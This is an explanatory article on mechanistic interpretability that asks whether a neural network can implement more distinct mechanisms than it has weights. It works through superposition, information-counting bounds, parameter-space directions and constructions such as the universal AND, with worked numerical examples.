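# Can a Neural Network Implement More Distinct Mechanisms Than It Has Parameters?

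## What the question asks and what is being counted

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training changes these numbers little by little until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Because nobody sets the weights by hand, nobody knows in advance what any of them does. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field surveyed in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), try to find out by studying a trained network's internal mechanisms. One of the field's central ideas is that a network can represent far more properties of its input than it has units. It is less obvious whether a network can also carry out more separate computations, or mechanisms, than it has weights. The answer depends heavily on what counts as a mechanism.

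### A network small enough to write out

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, usually adds one more parameter (a bias), and applies a nonlinear function to the total. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The neuron's output for a given network input is its activation. A layer's activations form a vector, which is a point in a space with one dimension per neuron.

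Take a network with three inputs, two neurons in the middle and three outputs. The inputs are amounts of red, green and blue between 0 and 1, an example from Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*. The network's job is to squeeze the three numbers through the two middle neurons and get them back at the other end. Each colour has two weights, one for each middle neuron, and so has a direction in the plane:

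- red: (1, 0)
- green: (−1/2, √3/2)
- blue: (−1/2, −√3/2)

The three directions point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. For simplicity, the middle neurons pass their sums on without a ReLU. Each output neuron takes the dot product of the middle vector with one colour's direction (multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results), adds a bias and applies ReLU. The network has two middle neurons and three output neurons, with six weights into the middle neurons, six out of them and three biases. The outgoing weights are copies of the incoming ones, so training sets nine numbers rather than fifteen.

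With the biases set to zero, an input of pure red, (1, 0, 0), gives the middle vector (1, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. ReLU sets the two negative ones to zero, so the output is (1, 0, 0), which matches the input. Red and green together give dot products of 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so the output shows the right two colours at half strength. All three colours together cancel out, so the middle vector is (0, 0) and the output is black.

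Even a better readout could not recover every colour mix. Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out that dark red (1/3, 0, 0) and salmon (1, 2/3, 2/3) map to the same point on the plane, so no later layer could distinguish them. But if at most two colours ever occur together, each point corresponds to only one mix.

### Storing more features than neurons

Red, green and blue stand for features here. A feature is a property of the input, or an intermediate result, that a network represents, often as a direction in activation space. Representation in superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions.

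The idea came into interpretability mainly through *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). Others had speculated about it, and mathematicians had long studied the related problem of compressed sensing, but the paper's authors knew of no earlier clear demonstration in a neural network. They trained networks designed like the one in the colour example, with five features of unequal importance and two middle dimensions, and varied how often each feature was zero. When the features were nearly always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged in two opposite pairs. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

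Sparsity, meaning that only a few features are active on any one input, matters because overlapping directions interfere. When one feature is active, the readouts of features with overlapping directions pick up a little of it. A ReLU with a slightly negative bias can usually remove one such disturbance, but many at once add up to something that looks like a real signal. Elhage and colleagues found that storing extra features is never worthwhile without the ReLU. *Alternative Models of Superposition* disputes that this holds in general, using toy models designed as counterexamples.

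In D dimensions, at most D directions can be exactly perpendicular, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with D. If M directions are random, the chance that a given pair has a dot product larger than some tolerance ε is at most about 2e^(−ε²D/2). There are about M²/2 pairs, so one expects no pair to exceed the tolerance if M is below roughly e^(ε²D/4). This exponential growth goes back to the 1984 Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which is about mapping points into fewer dimensions while nearly preserving the distances between them.

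The exponential grows slowly at first. With ε = 0.1 and D = 1,000, the formula gives 12 directions, far fewer than the 1,000 perpendicular ones. At D = 4,096 it gives about 28,000. Doubling the width squares the number, so D = 8,192 gives about 780 million.

That calculation is for two directions at a time, but a real input has several features active at once. When k are active, each pair can overlap by at most ε/k to keep the total interference below ε. Substituting ε/k into the formula gives a required width of about 4k² ln M/ε². Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, prove that a width growing like k² log M is enough, and that no arrangement of directions does much better if the readout is linear (a plain weighted sum of activations). More elaborate readouts would reduce k² to about k, but a linear readout is the kind the next layer's neurons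 can compute in a single step. The k² growth also assumes the worst case. Ivanitskiy and colleagues show that when features are either on or off and the active ones are random, D neurons can handle nearly D active features (up to a logarithm), compared with about √D when an adversary picks them.

Some evidence suggests that real language models use this room. In *Representational Capacity*, Guha (2026) measured the overlaps between token embeddings, the vectors that stand for words and word pieces, in dozens of open models. In one group, mostly the wider models, the typical tolerance was below 0.1, and the embeddings were packed more tightly than the random-direction formula predicts. In another group, the embeddings showed no such near-perpendicular structure. Guha hypothesizes that the measurement carries over to features, which are not the same thing as embeddings.

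The networks described so far do not have more features than weights. In the colour network, each feature has its own bias and two weights for its direction. The pentagon network has five features, two middle neurons and 15 parameters. With superposition, a network can store more features than it has neurons, but a network of this design cannot store more features than it has weights, because each extra feature adds its own weights.

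### From storing to computing

The colour network only reproduces its input. A network that computes has to produce values that were not in its input, such as whether two features are both present. For inputs that are 0 or 1, one neuron can compute this logical AND, since ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) equals 1 when both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise.

Elhage and colleagues suggested that neural networks in practice noisily simulate much larger, sparser ones. If that is literally true, the simulated network has more connections as well as more neurons than the real one, and it is unclear how the real network's weights could represent all of those connections.

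A network needs far more neurons to compute features than to store them. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, show that a layer can store m features with as few as about log m neurons, while computing m new features, such as the ANDs of m chosen pairs, takes at least about √m neurons. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025) finds the same contrast when small multi-layer networks are packed inside a large one. The number the large network can store grows exponentially with its width D, but the number it can run grows only as D². Two neighbouring layers of D neurons have D² weights between them, so the number it can run grows in proportion to the number of weights.

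The claim under test comes from Bushnaq and Mendel's (2024) *Circuits in Superposition*, an earlier post on the same packing problem. They accept that a network can have more features than its activation spaces have dimensions, but conclude that "it can't implement more distinct operations than the dimension of its parameter space". Parameter space has one dimension for each weight, so a network with N weights could implement at most N distinct operations. In short, they claim that there is no superposition in parameter space.

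Bushnaq and Mendel support this conclusion with a construction that packs many small networks into a large one. The construction fails once the small networks have more weights in total than the large one. They also point out that every operation takes some minimum number of bits to specify, and that the weights have to store those bits. They presented the conclusion as very tentative and doubted that real networks work quite as their construction does. According to a note added to the post in August 2025, some of the mathematics was wrong, but the errors did not much affect the main conclusions.

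### Three things people count

That claim depends heavily on what "operations" means, and researchers do not agree on what the word should cover. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes a field in which some work explains individual neurons, some explains learned features, and some explains circuits built from those features, while work on recurrent networks may explain whole trajectories of activations. Three choices matter most for counting.

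**Functions that can be read out.** In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) work with logic gates such as AND. They treat a function as present in a layer if some weighted sum of the layer's activations is within ε of the function's value on every allowed input. The weights in this sum need not be parameters of the network.

A circuit is a small computation embedded in a larger network, often with several steps. In *Circuits in Superposition 2*, each circuit is a small network with several layers, and its intermediate results do not add to the total number of circuits.

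**Behaviours.** These are the things a user would list: the network adds, translates, completes rhymes.

Addition shows how much the totals can differ. Barez and colleagues mention several studies of small networks trained to add, but the parts of a hand-built one are easier to count. Suppose a network adds two numbers between 0 and 1,023, each written as ten binary digits. It works from right to left, as on paper. At each position it adds the two digits and the carry to get s, which is 0, 1, 2 or 3. Three neurons compute ReLU(s), ReLU(s − 1) and ReLU(s − 2). The new carry is the second output minus the third. The digit to write down is the first output, minus twice the second, plus twice the third. For example, s = 3 correctly gives a carry of 2 − 1 = 1 and a digit of 3 − 4 + 2 = 1. Each position uses nine input weights, three biases and five weights to combine the outputs. The whole adder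 has 30 neurons and 170 parameters, not counting whatever is needed to hold later digits until they are used.

| What one counts | Total | Where the number comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes/no functions of s that one can read out | 140 | 14 at each position |
| Functions the adder actually uses | 20 | a digit and a carry at each position |
| Copies of the one-position circuit | 10 | one for each position |
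| Different circuits | 1 | all ten copies have the same weights |
| Behaviours, as skills | 1 | it adds |
| Behaviours, as questions answered | 1,048,576 | every pair of numbers from 0 to 1,023 |

The 140 is based on the yes/no functions of s. Since s has four possible values, there are 2⁴ = 16 such functions, two of which are constant. Each of the other 14 equals some weighted sum of the three neurons plus a constant, even those that are useless for addition, such as "exactly two of the three are on".

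So one network with 170 parameters has 1 mechanism or more than a million, and no fact about the network is in dispute.

Behaviour is a particularly poor guide to a network's internal mechanism. In *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), 30 small recurrent networks (which read their input one step at a time) all learned to track with 100% accuracy whether a string of bits had so far contained an odd number of ones. The smallest set of hidden units that met a fixed threshold for carrying the task had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

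### What "distinct" has to mean

Without a restriction on what counts as "distinct", the number of mechanisms has no upper limit. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that, unless one requires the smallest circuit, rewriting an intermediate variable in different coordinates or adding a variable that does nothing gives another circuit that is just as faithful to the network. Finding the smallest circuit is computationally intractable in general. A sensible count has to treat circuits that differ only in these ways as one mechanism.

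Mechanisms can also overlap in content. The million sums are not a million mechanisms in any useful sense, because anyone who knows the rule for addition knows all of them. The ten copies of the one-position circuit have the same problem, and so do the 14 functions at each position, which are all mixtures of three activations and a constant. Requiring mechanisms to be independent rules these cases out, because it means that no mechanism's specification can be even partly inferred from the others. Ten circuits for ten unrelated tasks could meet this requirement.

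Independence does not determine where one mechanism ends and the next begins. A commenter on Bushnaq and Mendel's post asked why two small networks in series should count as two networks rather than one deeper network. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) offer a partial answer in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They avoid a firm definition of "mechanism", but assume that a typical network does not use all of its mechanisms on every input, or at least not all to the same degree. If two pieces of a computation can be used separately, that is a reason to count them as two mechanisms, and it is hard to see what would justify doing so if they always run together. The adder's ten positions always run together, which is another reason to call the adder a single mechanism.

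The same authors treat a network's weights as one long vector and look for parts that add up to it. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) had argued for locating mechanisms in this space of weights, partly because a mechanism can spread over many neurons and can work on features in superposition. If each mechanism is a direction in a space with N dimensions, Bushnaq and Mendel's claim is that a network cannot have more of these directions than the space has dimensions, although superposition allows this for features in activation space.

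A total means little unless we also specify a standard of success and a unit of capacity. The standard of success sets how large an error is tolerable and on which inputs. For example, the colour network handles three features if its inputs are always single colours, but it fails on white. Capacity is measured in weights in the headline version of the claim and in bits in the argument from information. The two limits agree only if specifying one operation takes about as many bits as one weight can hold.

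## Counting proofs: how many independent functions the weights can specify

In *Circuits in Superposition*, Bushnaq and Mendel support their claim with two footnotes that give different limits. One is about directions, because a network cannot have more linearly independent task vectors than its parameter space has dimensions. The other is the argument from information, which is based on counting bits.

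### Counting bits

Suppose each weight has b usable bits, so that it can take 2^b distinguishable values (eight values for 3 bits). Some limit on precision is essential. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) points out that a layer of finite width could carry any number of different messages if its activations had unlimited precision. Similarly, a single weight with unlimited digits could store any amount of information.

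N weights of b bits each have 2^(Nb) possible settings. For a fixed architecture (the arrangement of neurons and connections), the setting determines the function, so the architecture can compute at most 2^(Nb) different functions.

Now suppose the network has to carry out T mechanisms, each of which could have been any one of 2^h equally likely alternatives. Specifying one mechanism then takes h bits. If the mechanisms are independent, every combination of alternatives is possible, which makes 2^(Th) combinations. Different combinations are different functions and need different settings, so 2^(Th) cannot exceed 2^(Nb). In other words:

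T × h ≤ N × b

For example, two 3-bit weights have 64 possible settings. Three independent mechanisms with four alternatives each also have 64 combinations, so the count allows two weights to specify three mechanisms. A fourth such mechanism would bring the total to 256 combinations, more than the 64 available settings.

The bound therefore limits the total number of bits. It gives "at most one mechanism per weight" only when a mechanism takes at least as many bits to specify as a weight can hold (h ≥ b). The small networks that Bushnaq and Mendel pack together easily meet this condition. A circuit with 100 weights that all matter takes about 100b bits, so at most about N/100 such circuits fit. A single logic gate may not meet the condition, and a memorised yes/no answer does not, because it takes only one bit.

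In another footnote they write, "We can't specify more operations than we have bits to specify them in". This gives a limit of Nb operations, b times the limit of N in their headline claim. Even this higher limit depends on every operation taking at least one bit to specify, and a predictable operation takes less.

The argument also depends on the tasks being independent. Bushnaq and Mendel reason that the shortest description of the large network must be at least as long as the shortest descriptions of the small networks combined. This is right for unrelated tasks, but for related ones, such as the adder's ten identical circuits, the sum can greatly overestimate the length needed.

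The bound is slightly loose, because different settings can give the same function. For example, a network with 500 inputs, 1,000 hidden neurons and 500 outputs has a million weights. Reordering the hidden neurons along with their weights doesn't change the function it computes. There are 1,000! such orders, so this redundancy accounts for about 8,500 bits, out of a total of 3.6 million if each weight holds 3.6 bits.

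### Turning the count into a theorem

Adler and Shavit make this argument rigorous and extend it to networks that make mistakes. They work with a "parameter-driven algorithm", a fixed procedure that takes a string of bits and an ordinary input and returns an output. For every function in some family, some string must make the procedure compute that function. In a neural network, the procedure is the architecture and the string is the weights.

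Counting proofs allow any procedure for decoding the string, even one that no computer could run. Their lower bounds therefore hold for any wiring and any activation function. But the bounds don't include the work of decoding, which a real network has to do with its own neurons.

Their Theorem 4.1 covers procedures that never make mistakes. For almost all functions in the family, the parameter string must be at least log₂ N bits long, where N is the number of functions in the family. In the proof, Alice and Bob share the procedure and a numbered list of the functions. To send Bob a number, Alice sends him the parameter string for the function with that number. Bob runs the procedure on every possible input, recognises the function and looks up its number. If most of the strings were much shorter than the numbers written in binary, Alice could compress arbitrary messages, which is impossible.

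The theorem covers only "almost all" functions because a few can have short strings. It also holds only to within a few bits. For example, fewer than one function in 1,024 can have a string more than ten bits shorter than the limit. Neither qualification matters for a network whose N weights always take up Nb bits, because every string has the same length.

The bound can fail if mistakes are allowed. Adler and Shavit give the example of a family whose functions all agree except on one input. A procedure that always returns the same answer for that input is wrong on at most that one input, and it needs no parameters.

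Theorem 4.2 gets around this by treating functions as codewords. In an error-correcting code, the codewords differ in enough places that a message with a few wrong symbols is still closest to the correct codeword. The codeword for a function is the full table of its outputs. If the network may be wrong on a fraction ε of the inputs, with ε below one half, the theorem uses a set of functions in which any two differ on more than a fraction 2ε of the inputs. A faulty version of one function then disagrees with the correct version on at most ε of the inputs, and with every other function in the set on more than ε, so Bob can identify the function by picking the closest match. For almost all functions in the set, the weights again need at least log₂ of the set's size in bits.

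### The bounds for pairwise ANDs

The main application is to a network that must compute m′ ANDs, each of a different pair of input features. The proof fixes the m′ pairs, and the family consists of all the orders in which their results could appear at the outputs, so it has m′! members. Each of the m′ test inputs switches on only the two features of one pair. It should turn on exactly one output, and the order determines which one.

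To allow for mistakes, Adler and Shavit pick orders one at a time and discard every order too similar to one already picked. This leaves at least ((1 − 2ε)m′)! orders. The logarithm of this number grows like m′ log m′, so the weights need at least some constant times m′ log m′ bits once m′ is large.

Allowing errors does not lower the bound much. For 100,000 ANDs, the bound is about 1.52 million bits if the network must make no errors, and about 1.35 million if it may be wrong on 5% of the test inputs.

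As Shi and colleagues explain, if a network has to compute only a few of the possible ANDs, most inputs with two active features should turn on no outputs. A network that always returned zeros would then be right on nearly all of them. The proof avoids this problem by testing only on pairs that the network has to detect.

To turn the bound on bits into a bound on neurons, Adler and Shavit assume a fixed number of layers, each with D × D weights, and a fixed number of bits per weight. Such a network has on the order of D² bits, so D has to grow at least like √(m′ log m′). This means that D neurons per layer can compute at most on the order of D²/log D ANDs. Adler and Shavit describe this as the first limit on the number of computed features that is less than exponential in the number of neurons. Their algorithm uses a width within a factor of about √(log m′) of the minimum.

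The limit of D²/log D is slightly stricter than one AND per weight, because the number of ANDs allowed per weight slowly shrinks as D grows. Adler and Shavit conclude that a network's parameter count gives a fairly good estimate of how many features it computes. That seems reasonable for this family if one ignores constants and logarithms. But whether there are slightly fewer or slightly more mechanisms than weights depends on the constants, which the theorem does not determine.

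Limits stated in neurons also depend more on the details of the setup than limits stated in bits. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) analyses how many features a fixed-width layer can tolerate when computing conjunctions such as AND. In that analysis, the choice of a single bias can determine whether the layer tolerates m features or only the fourth root of m.

### A limit on families of networks

The theorem is about one architecture that can compute every member of a family, depending on its weights. It does not rule out a small network for any particular set of ANDs. Shi and colleagues stress that an individual function can have a much smaller implementation, so they are cautious about Adler and Shavit's suggestion that the bound limits how far one can compress a trained model. To apply the bound this way, one would first have to show that the model's task is like the tasks in the theorem.

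A trained language model is a single function, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. Adler and Shavit sketch a way to apply it by considering the same architecture trained on many different shuffles of a text of r words. If sufficiently different shuffles always led to sufficiently different functions, the weights would need on the order of r log r bits. They do not try to prove this premise, and it cannot hold when the text is large compared with the network. A million weights at 3.6 bits each can distinguish the shuffles of at most a few hundred thousand words. With a longer text, some very different shuffles must produce exactly the same weights.

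### How much depends on the order of the outputs

Every network in the AND family computes the same set of ANDs, and the networks differ only in which output gives which result. The m′ log m′ bits in the proof therefore specify only this routing, not which ANDs to compute.

Whether routing should count depends on the layer. It matters at the final outputs, because a user needs to know what each number represents. In a hidden layer, the order of the results is just a matter of labelling, because one can swap two of them and adjust the next layer's weights to match without changing the function the whole network computes.

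Adler and Shavit also prove a bound for the case where only the set of ANDs matters. With m input features there are m(m − 1)/2 possible pairs, and the network has to compute the ANDs of some set of m′ pairs. To do this without errors, it needs at least about m′ log₂(number of possible pairs/m′) bits in its weights. If the set contains only a tiny share of the possible pairs, this still grows like m′ log m. If it contains a fixed share, such as half, the logarithm becomes a constant and the bound grows only like m′.

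The bound also grows like m′ when errors are allowed, provided that the network is wrong on less than one eighth of the test inputs and the set contains at most half of the possible pairs. The proof considers sets of m′ ANDs chosen from 2m′ candidates and keeps only sets that differ in at least m′/2 places. The constants are loose, and the proof guarantees only about 0.18 bits per AND. At 3.6 bits per weight, that would allow 20 ANDs per weight, but this number reflects the weak guarantee and is not evidence that such a network exists.

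Adler and Shavit acknowledge that their sharpest results may overstate the constraints on tasks where order does not matter. They also note that they study structured yes/no functions and inputs with very few active features, whereas real networks work with continuous values. Another limitation they list is that the resources their algorithm needs grow exponentially with the number of active features.

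### A million weights

Experiments on trained transformers have found roughly b = 3.6 usable bits per weight, which corresponds to about twelve distinguishable values. At that rate, a network with N = 1,000,000 weights has 3.6 million usable bits in total.

Suppose the network has to compute an ordered list of ANDs, each combining two of 1,000 input features. There are 499,500 possible pairs, so specifying each AND takes log₂ 499,500 ≈ 18.9 bits. Dividing 3.6 million bits by 18.9 gives about 190,000 ANDs, or roughly one for every five weights.

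Now suppose that order does not matter and the network has to compute the ANDs of half of all possible pairs. One yes/no bit per pair is enough to specify the set, so the 249,750 ANDs take 499,500 bits, or 2 bits each. At that rate, the bound alone would permit 1.8 ANDs per weight, and these ANDs would take up the capacity of only about 139,000 weights. Filling all million weights at the same rate would take about 2,700 features, which have 3.6 million pairs, and the network would compute the ANDs of 1.8 million of them.

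Specifying the order of the same 249,750 ANDs in a list would take about 16.5 bits per AND, so order accounts for most of the difference between the two cases.

| What the network has to compute (1,000 features) | Bits per AND | ANDs permitted per weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An ordered list of pairs | 18.9 | 0.19 |
| A set with 1% of all pairs | 8.1 | 0.45 |
| A set with 10% of all pairs | 4.7 | 0.77 |
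| A set with 20% of all pairs | 3.6 | 1.0 |
| A set with 50% of all pairs | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| A set with 90% of all pairs | 0.5 | 6.9 |
| All pairs | 0 | no limit |

Once the set contains more than about a fifth of all pairs, an AND takes fewer bits to specify than a weight holds. At 90%, listing the missing pairs takes fewer bits than listing the ones present. If the network has to compute every pair, there is nothing left to specify, so the information bound disappears. As Shi and colleagues point out, this is why networks that compute all pairwise ANDs can be narrower than Adler and Shavit's bound without contradicting it.

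The result for ordered lists also depends on b. If each weight had 32 usable bits, the nominal size of a common number format, the bound would permit 1.7 ordered ANDs per weight instead of 0.19. So the bound can be above or below one mechanism per weight, depending on how much of a weight's precision a network can use.

The bound limits how many functions the weights can specify, but it doesn't show that a network can reach that limit. It treats the weights as a file that some unlimited procedure can decompress. A real network has to unpack the specification with the same weights and neurons that carry out the computation, while keeping interference low. No known construction follows from the figure of 1.8. Adler and Shavit's algorithm needs on the order of m′ log² m′ weights for m′ ANDs, so it computes fewer ANDs per weight as the number of ANDs grows.

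### Counting directions

The other argument treats mechanisms as directions in parameter space and does not involve bits. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* supports this view by noting that training repeatedly adds small vectors to a network's weights. It also notes that the full weight vector implements everything the network does and the zero vector implements nothing, so individual mechanisms should lie somewhere in between. For example, the paper contends that although a network might store the fact that the sky is blue across several layers, a single vector in parameter space would still implement it.

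A single D × D weight matrix can be the sum of more than D mechanisms, where each mechanism is a rank-one matrix that reads one direction and writes one direction. The rank of the weight matrix, which is the number of independent directions in its output, is at most D, but it is only the smallest number of rank-one matrices that add up to the weight matrix.

Take D = 2, and write a matrix as its top row followed by its bottom row. Here are four rank-one pieces:

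- [1 0; 0 0] reads input 1 and writes output 1
- [0 1; 0 0] reads input 2 and writes output 1
- [0 0; 1 0] reads input 1 and writes output 2
- [0 0; 0 1] reads input 2 and writes output 2

Each of the four matrices has its 1 where the others have 0, so none is a combination of the others. This makes 2² = 4 linearly independent matrices, even though no 2 × 2 matrix has rank above 2. Their sum, [1 1; 1 1], has rank 1. In general, there can be up to D² linearly independent rank-one D × D matrices, one for each weight.

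Methods that decompose weights use this room. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) and the later method of Bushnaq and colleagues can split a matrix into more rank-one subcomponents than it has rows or columns. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a toy network in which layers of width 21 implement 64 rank-one circuits, only one of which is active at a time. The number of circuits is about three times the width but far below the 441 weights in a 21 × 21 matrix.

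The same toy network shows why rank is a poor guide to the number of mechanisms. The circuits come in groups of eight that share their origin or target neurons. If eight pieces write to the same direction, their sum writes only to that direction, so it has rank one. A decomposition could therefore describe eight circuits as one piece, and the basic penalty on the number of active pieces would not favor separating them. The method includes a further penalty partly for this reason.

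### What happens beyond D² directions

A fifth rank-one piece in the 2 × 2 example must be a combination of the other four. One such piece is [1 1; 1 1], which adds the two inputs and writes the sum to both outputs. A network with only this piece has the same weights as a network with all four earlier pieces, so we can't tell from the weights which description is right.

This rules out more than D² mechanisms whose strengths can all vary freely and be recovered from the weights. For example, five unknown strengths cannot be recovered from four numbers. For a network with N weights, the corresponding limit is N.

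The limit on independent functions does not rule out writing the weights as a sum of more than N pieces, which is always possible, or storing more than N yes/no choices in them. For example, a single weight could be the sum of some of the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8. These numbers all lie on the same line, so only one of them is linearly independent. But all 16 possible combinations have different sums, so which of the four are present can be read from the weight. Storing the weight takes 4 bits, in line with the bound T × h ≤ N × b for four one-bit choices. It would be a stretch to call the four numbers four mechanisms, though, because they all multiply the same input and the network cannot use one without the others.

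Linear independence does not guarantee separate mechanisms either. For example, a 2 × 2 matrix that doubles every vector equals a sum of three linearly independent rank-one pieces, one for each of the red, green and blue directions in the three-colour network. But removing the red piece still lets red through at a third of its former strength, and it mixes some red into the output for green. The matrix is better described as one operation on all three colours. In this way, a layer can handle far more features than it has neurons without performing a separate operation on each.

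Superposition in activations relies on sparsity, which the weights lack because they are the same for every input and always contain all T pieces at once. This makes it hard for a network to store extra mechanisms in the weights with only a little interference, even though parameter space, like activation space, has room for exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions.

Suppose a D × D matrix is the sum of T rank-one pieces, each of which reads one random direction and writes another, with all directions of length 1. If the input is the direction that one piece reads, that piece contributes 1 to the output along the direction it writes. Each of the other pieces contributes the product of two random overlaps, both typically about 1/√D, so its contribution is about 1/D in size. These contributions have random signs, so together they add noise of about √T/D.

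With D = 1,000, there are a million weights. Ten thousand pieces produce noise of about 0.1, which a threshold can usually remove. A million pieces produce noise of about 1, as large as the signal. The noise depends on the ratio of pieces to weights, since √T/D equals √(T/N). This holds for random pieces and a linear readout when only one piece is in use. If several are in use at once, the noise is larger and fewer pieces fit.

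## Cases where a network computes more functions than it has weights

Some networks in the literature compute more functions than they have weights, a few by a factor of thousands. None violates the information bound, T × h ≤ N × b. In each case, either a function takes fewer bits to specify than a weight can hold, or some of those bits are stored outside the weights.

### Every pair of features at once

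*Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition* (Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni, 2024) poses a problem called the universal AND, in which a single layer must compute the AND of every pair of m yes/no features with as few neurons as possible. Using one neuron per pair would work, but a million features would then require about 500 billion neurons.

The solution connects neurons to features at random. Each neuron reads each feature with some small probability, always with a weight of 1, and has a bias of −1. A neuron therefore outputs 0 if it reads one active feature and 1 if it reads two. Averaging the outputs of all the neurons that read both feature A and feature B indicates whether both features are on.

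Suppose that 25 neurons read both, and that two of the 25 also read a third feature, C.

- If only A and B are on, all 25 neurons output 1, so the average is 1.
- If A, B and C are on, 23 neurons output 1 and two output 2, so the average is 1.08.
- If only A and C are on, 23 neurons output 0 and two output 1, so the average is 0.08.

Each additional active feature adds a similar error, so the method works only when few features are active at once. Hänni and colleagues, who proved theorems based on the construction, assume that the number of active features stays fixed as m grows.

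The required width depends on how the input represents the features. If each feature has its own input, the number of neurons only has to grow as a power of log m. If the features are already in superposition, the abstract gives a width of about m^(2/3), while the theorem for a single layer gives about √m, both up to logarithmic factors. The m^(2/3) width also covers deep circuits, which need extra layers to correct errors.

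If we use the larger figure and ignore the logarithms, a layer of 10,000 neurons handles a million features, which form 5 × 10¹¹ pairs. If the features are in superposition in 10,000 input dimensions, the layer has 10⁸ weights and computes about 5,000 ANDs per weight. If each feature has its own input, the layer has 10¹⁰ weights and still computes 50 ANDs per weight.

The logarithmic factors are large at these sizes. In the proof for separate inputs, a neuron reads a feature with probability log² m/√D, which comes to 1.9 for a million features and 10,000 neurons. A probability can't exceed 1, so the proof doesn't apply to a network of this size, and the example only illustrates how the numbers scale. The proof also requires about log⁸ m/ε² neurons, which is 1.3 billion even before dividing by ε², though still far below 500 billion. Vaintrob and colleagues expected real models to need a different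 method to keep errors low at realistic sizes, and Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, found that networks trained on this task learn a different, dense solution.

### Why random weights are enough

Hänni and colleagues also prove that a wide enough layer with normally distributed random weights and zero biases computes the universal AND without training. To read off the AND of two features, one adds the outputs of the neurons where the two features' weights have the same sign and subtracts the outputs of those where the signs differ.

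Suppose the weights are standard normal and no other features are active. When both features are on, neurons whose weights for the two features have the same sign output 0.80 on average, and the others output 0.33 because their weights partly cancel. When only one feature is on, the other feature's weight has no effect, so both groups average 0.40. The difference between the averages is therefore 0.47 when both features are on and zero otherwise. Random fluctuations in this difference shrink as 1/√D, where D is the width of the layer. The grouping differs for each pair of features, so the same activations can be used for all pairs.

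Nobody chose these weights to compute particular ANDs, so they contain no information about which ANDs to compute. None is needed, because the task is always to compute the AND of every pair, and the information bound sets no limit on that task.

The limit applies again when a network has to use some ANDs and not others. Specifying one pair out of 5 × 10¹¹ takes 38.9 bits, so a following layer with 10⁸ weights of 3.6 bits each could select an ordered list of at most about 9 million ANDs, or one for every eleven weights. The other ANDs would remain readable, but the network would not use them.

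This also helps to explain why the algorithm of Vaintrob and colleagues beats Adler and Shavit's lower bound. Adler and Shavit acknowledge that it does, and attribute this to the algorithm's inputs and outputs not being in superposition. That can't be the whole explanation, since they also point out that their bound on bits holds with or without superposition. The more basic reason is that a layer that makes all pairs readable doesn't select or order any of them. The selection happens in the readouts, which Vaintrob and colleagues write as one enormous matrix with a row for every pair. They don't claim that any practical network contains such a layer.

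The random-weight result is a reason for caution about linear probes in trained networks. A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations fitted to detect a concept, and researchers commonly use one to test whether a network represents that concept. Hänni and colleagues note that a probe can succeed even if the network never uses the concept. They suggest that this may be why researchers could read the XOR ("one or the other but not both") of arbitrary concepts from language models. The XOR of x₁ and x₂ is x₁ + x₂ minus twice their AND, so if every AND can be read from a layer, every XOR can be too.

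Vaintrob and colleagues found the same limit in attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between positions in a text. They wanted a head to look back at an earlier position whenever the current position had one feature of a chosen pair and the earlier position had the other. Their head adds up one rank-one matrix for each chosen pair, and the interference exceeds the signal once there is roughly one pair per parameter. A head can check for more pairs if the pairs have some structure. For example, a head can use the identity matrix alone to test whether two positions share a feature, for as many features as interference allows.

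### Weights with many digits

A weight with enough digits can hold a whole row of a table. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) uses such weights to build a ReLU network that stores any table of yes/no answers. The input picks a row and a column, and the network returns the answer in that cell.

Suppose one row reads yes, no, yes, yes. Written as binary digits after the point, this row is the number 0.1011. The first layer has one such number as a weight for each row. Only the chosen row's input is on, so the first neuron outputs that row's number. The later layers extract its digits from left to right. The first digit is 1 if the number is at least 1/2, which a few ReLU neurons with very steep slopes can test. The layers subtract 1/2 if the digit is 1, then double the result, which moves the next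 digit to the first place after the point.

A table with 1,000 rows and 30 columns takes 1,962 parameters in 153 layers, according to the formula in the paper. The network gives 30,000 independent answers, about 15 for each parameter. But each of the 1,000 row weights needs 30 binary digits, so together they hold 30,000 bits, one per answer. If a weight could hold only 3.6 bits, storing the table would take at least 8,300 weights.

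Bartlett and colleagues built this network to study the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of functions is. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which a network can produce every possible pattern of yes/no answers by changing its weights. They prove that for ReLU networks with N weights and L layers, the largest VC dimension is between constant multiples of N L log(N/L) and N L log N. A deep network can therefore have a VC dimension many times its number of weights. If the neurons can only switch between fixed values, the largest VC dimension is about N log N regardless of depth. These results allow weights of unlimited precision.

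A large VC dimension only guarantees that a network can fit every labelling of one well-chosen set of inputs. *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021) shows that about √Q weights are enough to memorise almost any Q input-output pairs. The inputs must be some minimum distance apart, because some sets that don't meet this condition need a number of weights proportional to Q.

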